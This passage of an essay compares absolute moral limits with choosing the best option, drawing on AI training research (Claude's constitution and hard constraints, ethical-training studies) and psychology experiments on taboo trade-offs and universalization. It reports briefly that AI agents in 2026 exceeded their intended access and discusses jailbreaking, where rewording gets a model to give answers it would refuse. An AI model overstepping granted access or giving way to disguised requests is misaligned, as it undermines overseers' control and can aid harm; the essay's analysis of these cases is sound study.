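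The designer can solve this by letting the second reward depend on what the program did in the first case. As with the dinner guest and the last apple, the rule can be expressed with a fuller description, provided somebody knows what to put in it. A language model's developers often score a whole answer at once, so the score can reflect everything in it. But if they score each conversation separately, the scores can't reward treating two users alike when either treatment would be acceptable by itself.

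### What current models do

Experiments are needed to show which limits trained models actually keep, since these arguments don't settle it. One relevant ability is noticing when none of the listed options is acceptable. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2025), Góral and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions in arithmetic, medicine and other subjects, with no correct answer listed. Models trained to be helpful and follow instructions often picked a wrong answer anyway. Models without that training were better at rejecting all the options, and among these, larger models did better than smaller ones. People who took a similar test also tended to pick one of the listed answers.

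The results suggest that a network trained to predict text can learn to reject every option on a menu, and that later training can weaken this ability. This supports part of Sarma's complaint about training for approval, but not the claim that such systems must always choose the best option offered. The models are now old, so the study is a poor guide to how often the latest models make this mistake.

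Some developers want their models to treat certain limits as absolute. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. Most of it asks Claude to weigh considerations against one another, but a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone create weapons capable of mass casualties, restricts which actions Claude may consider acceptable. Claude is not supposed to weigh these constraints against anything else, even when someone presents a persuasive argument for breaking one.

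Anthropic's constraints on Claude are very close to Nozick's side constraints. Claude must not help to build a weapon that the constraints cover, but it has no duty to do whatever would prevent other people from building one. Since every constraint forbids an action, Claude can satisfy all of them at once by refusing. Anthropic limits the constraints to flagrant cases, in which Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing something forbidden, and leaves doubtful cases to Claude's overall judgment. This avoids the worst effects of treating every tiny risk as a breach, but "quite likely" is still a threshold, and the problem of combining several smaller risks remains.

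A constitution describes what a developer wants, and training may or may not achieve it. In "Teaching Claude Why", Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) studied how far ethical training carries over to different situations, using older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it into fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is a rather different task. Training on documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits.

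Sarma predicts that training can only correct one known fault at a time, so a model that stops inventing legal citations will still invent medical records. The direct training fits that prediction fairly well, but the training in giving advice doesn't, because the model improved at something it hadn't practised. It may have learned something more general than a list of forbidden answers. During 2026, however, AI agents from several companies went beyond the access their developers intended to give them.

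Sarma's most direct evidence that models trade away their limits is jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that a model gives an answer it would normally refuse. On Sarma's account, the wording makes compliance score higher than refusal. But the wording may instead hide what is being requested, just as a forged passport could get a boy past a doorman who never knowingly admits anyone under eighteen. Researchers could test this by stating a forbidden request openly and steadily raising the benefits of granting it. If the model complies once the benefits are large enough, it is trading away the limit. If it complies only when the request is disguised, it has trouble recognising what it is being asked to do.

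No such test could prove that a limit is absolute. If a model refused in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of giving in could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Nor can we prove that an honest judge would refuse every bribe, since nobody has offered her every possible one. But we can usually ask her what she would do and why, and compare her answer with how she has behaved over many years. A new model has a much shorter record, and its developer may replace it within months.

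## How people separate the permissible from the best in experiments

An honest judge might refuse a bribe because she has compared taking it with turning it down, or because it never occurs to her to take it. Her refusal looks the same either way, so psychologists try to tell such cases apart by hurrying people, rewording questions and changing one detail of a story at a time. The results help to show whether people treat "Is this permissible?" and "Which option is best?" as separate questions.

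### Acts that seem impossible at first

If your car broke down on the way to the airport, you might call a friend or hail a taxi. You could also hijack the next car, but you probably wouldn't think of it. *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) tested whether people in a hurry treat such acts as impossible. According to *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017), participants read about problems like this one and judged 144 responses. Some responses were ordinary, and others were physically impossible (levitating to the airport), immoral, or irrational (selling the car in exchange for a ride). Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds to answer, and the other half could take their time.

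People in a hurry called the immoral or irrational acts impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, while people who had time to think rarely did. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2017), Cushman suggested that people save effort by treating everything they shouldn't do as impossible and concentrating on what is worth their time.

*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, from Phillips's laboratory at Dartmouth College, describes a replication with 192 people and 240 acts. Time pressure again made people more likely to call immoral and irrational acts impossible, but less likely to say this of physically impossible ones, so hurrying doesn't just make people say "no" more often. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, also replicated the effect, in a study whose design reviewers had approved in advance. The effect varied with how bad the act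 was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child.

These experiments may only show how people use the word "possible". "You can't do that" often means "you mustn't", so people in a hurry may have answered a question about what is allowed. Phillips describes some evidence against this in a post for Imperfect Cognitions (2017). When people judge whether someone was forced to act, their answers follow the hurried judgments of what was possible, not the considered ones. For instance, we might say that the stranded traveller had no choice but to miss her flight, although she could have hijacked a car. If hurried answers only reflected a loose use of "possible", it would be odd for them to predict judgments about force better than careful answers do.

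### Which options come to mind

Other experiments study which actions people think of, as distinct from which they call impossible. Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, propose that people choose in two stages. They first think, out of habit, of a few actions that have generally worked well in the past, whatever the present circumstances. They then work out what each would lead to now. A moderator with twenty possible responses to a complaint might remember the three that have served her best and examine only those. This saves her a lot of time, and she chooses worse only when the best response today is one that usually turns out badly. The paper's simulations suggest that this is a good compromise between effort and accuracy.

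Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) found support for the first stage in nine experiments with 3,972 Americans. Options came to mind according to their "cached" value, a stored estimate of how good an action generally is. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews work from several fields and concludes that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable.

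This fits Williams's claim that a decent person never considers certain acts, but it gives a less flattering explanation. A hospital director may never think of killing patients because it has never been a good idea, which is also why she never thinks of burning banknotes to heat the wards.

People can also change what they think about when doing so is useful. Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2024), in *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, showed people an unfinished block puzzle and six pieces that might complete it. Larger pieces earned more points, but only if they fitted, and participants had to rotate a piece in their heads to find out. Participants then chose between two pieces, and a quick answer suggested that they had already examined both. In the first two experiments, people started with the large, promising pieces. In three others, where the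 problem made it more useful to find the bad pieces, people thought about those instead.

That flexibility supports the comparative view, since people seemed to focus their attention where it would earn the most points. But nobody has a moral objection to using a puzzle piece, so the experiments don't show that the hospital director would start thinking about her patients' organs if the incentive were large enough.

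### When considering an exchange counts against you

Some people think it is wrong even to consider certain exchanges. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, call a value sacred if a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods. A trade-off is taboo if it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, and tragic if it sets two sacred values against each other. Drawing partly on Joseph Raz, they suggest that comparing can itself damage a relationship, so that someone who works out what price he would accept for a friend is already a worse friend, even if he turns the money down.

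In the first experiment, researchers recruited 127 students from political groups and classified 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and sales of things like votes, body organs and adoption rights. Average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones, but the libertarians were hardly bothered by either. What the students considered unacceptable to sell therefore depended a good deal on their political outlook.

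In the second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two dying boys. Some participants read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. They rated his decision on several scales, which the researchers combined into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

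| The choice | What Robert does | Outrage if he decides easily | Outrage if he finds it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1 million | Saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or $1 million | Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another boy | Saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny or another boy | Saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

In both cells of the top row, Robert has the same options and chooses to save the same child. People still thought much worse of him if he had struggled over the decision. When he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him for struggling.

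An ordinary calculation of costs and benefits can explain some of this. A manager who nearly took the money might take it next time, so his hesitation is evidence about what he will do. Robert also decided either quickly and easily or slowly and with difficulty, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people objected to the time he spent or to the temptation. Direct replications of this study are hard to find, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

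In the first experiment, liberals and conservatives were more willing to join a campaign against selling adoption rights if they had just considered a list of taboo sales. Liberals' willingness averaged 5.68 on a seven-point scale after reading the list and 4.35 before. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the students felt tainted and wanted to reaffirm their values, but they acknowledge that the list may simply have made the threat seem more real.

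People also relax these limits more easily than their anger suggests. According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often accept a taboo exchange once somebody describes it as a routine or tragic one. For example, if Robert said that the new equipment would save other children, he would be weighing lives against lives, although he would spend the same million dollars in the same way.

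### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you?"

Researchers often ask people about dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several. Some ask whether the sacrifice is acceptable, and others ask whether the participant would make it. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 240 students both questions about each of 15 moral dilemmas. On average, the students called the sacrifice acceptable 43 per cent of the time and said they would make it 51 per cent of the time. In at least 8 per cent of cases, a student said they would make a sacrifice they judged unacceptable. On nine dilemmas with no moral content, such as whether to repair a television or buy a new one for the same price, the two questions got the same results.

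The gap between the answers depended on who the victim was:

| Person to sacrifice | "Is it acceptable?" | "Would you?" |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, child, brother or sister | 38% | 30% |
| More distant relative | 42% | 40% |
| Close friend | 43% | 49% |
| Stranger | 50% | 58% |

Some people would do what they thought unacceptable when strangers were involved, and some would refuse to do what they thought acceptable when close relatives were involved. Saving more people made students more willing to say that an action was acceptable and that they would do it, by about the same amount.

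Some later findings point the same way. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered similar questions. Those with stronger psychopathic traits, particularly a lack of feeling, were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but the researchers found no such link with judging it acceptable. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19*, which used a dilemma about rationing treatment, more people chose the sacrifice when it was a plausible thing to do, but their moral judgments did not change significantly. Neither result is conclusive, because failing to find an effect on judgment doesn't prove there isn't one.

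The larger difficulty is that "would you?" is a different question from "which is best?". A woman might think that sacrificing her brother would be both permissible and best, and still know that she couldn't do it. Tassy and colleagues show that people separate judging from choosing, which is different from separating the permissible from the best.

In the Dartmouth experiments, researchers asked 584 people one of five questions about the same 240 acts: whether each was morally acceptable, was okay to do, should be allowed, should be done, or would meet with approval. They then measured how closely the answers to different questions correlated across acts. For immoral acts, the average correlation was 0.83 when people answered quickly and only 0.23 when they took longer. Answers diverged most between questions with clearly different meanings, such as whether an act is acceptable and whether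 someone should do it. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were fewer slow answers, which makes their averages noisier. But the drop suggests that people treat "may he?" and "should he?" as nearly the same question when they hurry, and distinguish them when they have time.

Framing a question as moral also changes how people answer it. For *The Importance of Moral Construal* (2012), researchers had people evaluate the same actions in either moral or practical terms. The moral evaluations were faster and more extreme, and people were more willing to apply them to everyone. A moderator who asks "is it wrong to suspend him without hearing from him?" may therefore reach a firmer conclusion than one who asks "is it a good idea?" about the same case.

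There is only weak evidence that people follow rules when they answer quickly and calculate when they answer slowly. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, about 1,100 people judged dilemmas either under time pressure or after a delay. They favoured the sacrifice in 48.6 per cent of cases under pressure and 45.3 per cent after a delay. The difference is not significant, and it is in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, a study of about 1,500 people, also found no significant effect of time pressure on judgments of what is morally repugnant.

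### What if everyone felt free to do it?

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) report the clearest experimental case of people forbidding the best option. They asked about John, one of twenty holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook would let him catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. No rule forbids the hook, and John knows that nobody else will use it.

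In one version, the other nineteen have no interest in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they are worried about the lake. John's options and their results are the same in both versions, and if he uses the hook, he gains and nobody loses. Yet among 608 participants, 76 per cent thought it was permissible for him to use the hook when the others weren't interested, and only 44 per cent when they were.

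Levine and colleagues think that many people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. This is slightly different from asking what would happen if everyone did it. A world in which everyone became a dentist would be a disaster, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to. In their model, n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U(n) is how well things would go for the group if they all did. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

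P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

Here τ is how strongly the results affect the judgment, and β is a general leaning towards yes or no. If τ is 1 and β is 0, an act has a 73 per cent chance of being accepted when the group would be one unit better off if everyone were free to do it, and a 12 per cent chance when the group would be two units worse off.

Two other explanations fit the results less well. Participants might have worried that the others would change their minds and start using the hook. But with nineteen other users the fish would die out whatever John did, so on that theory his own hook would hardly matter. Participants might also have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a local custom. To test this, the researchers told 250 people that all the others would refuse the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing. The custom was the same in every case, but only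 51 per cent said that John could use a hook when too many would destroy the fish, compared with 93 per cent when any number was safe.

In another version, John runs a tour boat and can use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everybody used it but would never harm his business. Acceptance still fell, from 71 per cent when the fishermen weren't interested in the oil to 42 per cent when they were, so people weren't just thinking about John's own interests either.

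Not everyone reasons this way. When Levine and colleagues gave each participant a series of cases, 55 per cent always allowed the hook and 18 per cent never did. Only the remaining 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly at the point where general use would start to harm the lake.

### Limits as shortcuts

A defender of the comparative view can accept most of these findings and say that moral limits are shortcuts. In one version of this idea, people or their ancestors found that some acts usually turned out badly, and people now reject those acts without repeating the calculation. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes*, help make this precise by distinguishing an aversion to seeing someone suffer from an aversion to performing an act. An actor might hate pretending to stab a colleague with a rubber knife, even though he knows nobody will get hurt. That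 aversion could be left over from cases in which stabbing did real harm.

The findings about what comes to mind fit this well. Actions come to mind by habit according to their general value, and people in a hurry exclude foolish acts along with wicked ones, so the filter doesn't seem to be specifically moral. Watkins and Brandt's work on war may fit too. They expected people's sense of what is possible to adjust to a setting where killing enemy soldiers is allowed, but it didn't adjust as they predicted. This could be because a stored value is slow to adjust, though there are many other possible explanations.

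The fishing hook is a poor fit for the stored-results version, because it is new and nobody has past results to store. A defender can instead argue that a limit approximates an agreement with less effort. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a 2025 review, groups universalising with other ways of working out what people could agree to, such as imagining how they would bargain. If the twenty holidaymakers had time to negotiate, they could do better than a total ban. The lake can support two of the new hooks, so they could draw lots for them and share the extra fish. A total ban gives up those fish, but it requires no meetings and is easy to check.

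On this reading, people who forbid the hook still decide what John may do by comparing results, in this case between a world where everyone feels free to use it and one where nobody does. That is good support for the idea that comparison can produce verdicts of permissibility. But they are not comparing John's own options, and they end up forbidding the one with the best results. An experimenter could test the reading by having the other nineteen tell John that he is welcome to use the hook. If the limit stands in for an agreement, most people should stop objecting once there is a real one.

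The anger at Robert is harder to explain as a shortcut. Shortcuts save time, so someone who takes longer to reach the same answer is inefficient rather than wicked. A defender of the shortcut explanation can reply that people distrust a man who has to think about it, and that a reputation for never weighing the tradeoff is valuable. This may well be true, but it explains why people benefit from having limits they refuse to reconsider, not whether the refusal is itself a calculation.

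Reflection also affects judgments of possibility and permissibility differently. In the Dartmouth experiments, people who took longer were more willing to call immoral acts possible, but no more willing to call them permissible. If prohibitions were only a quick way to avoid thinking about an act, we might expect some to weaken once people thought about it. The evidence isn't decisive, because carefully weighing the consequences would also rule out many of the acts. One was lying that a birthday cake for a school class contained no nuts when one of the children was allergic to them. A better test would use forbidden acts that have the best results, and give people enough time to see that they do.

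### Two processes and two properties

Even if better experiments established that people have one mental process for deciding what is permissible and another for deciding what is best, it wouldn't follow that permissibility and being best are different properties. People can use two processes to judge the same property. For example, most people can see at a glance that there are three dots on a page, but have to count to find that there are thirty. A single process can also respond to two different properties, as when a shopper judges both the ripeness and the sweetness of a melon by its smell.

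Experiments can't show that people are right to separate the two questions. Participants might have been wrong about John even if they had all condemned him, and a few objectors might have noticed something that everyone else missed. The results count more directly against philosophers' claims about what people think. Someone who says that ordinary morality obviously forbids John's hook has to explain why 44 per cent would allow it.

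Even if the shortcut theory is true, a limit could still have another justification. Most adults know that seven eights are fifty-six because they memorised it at school, but arithmetic is what makes it true. Similarly, a moderator may refuse to suspend people without a hearing because such suspensions have gone badly in the past. That would explain how she came to have the rule, but it wouldn't settle whether people have a right to a hearing.
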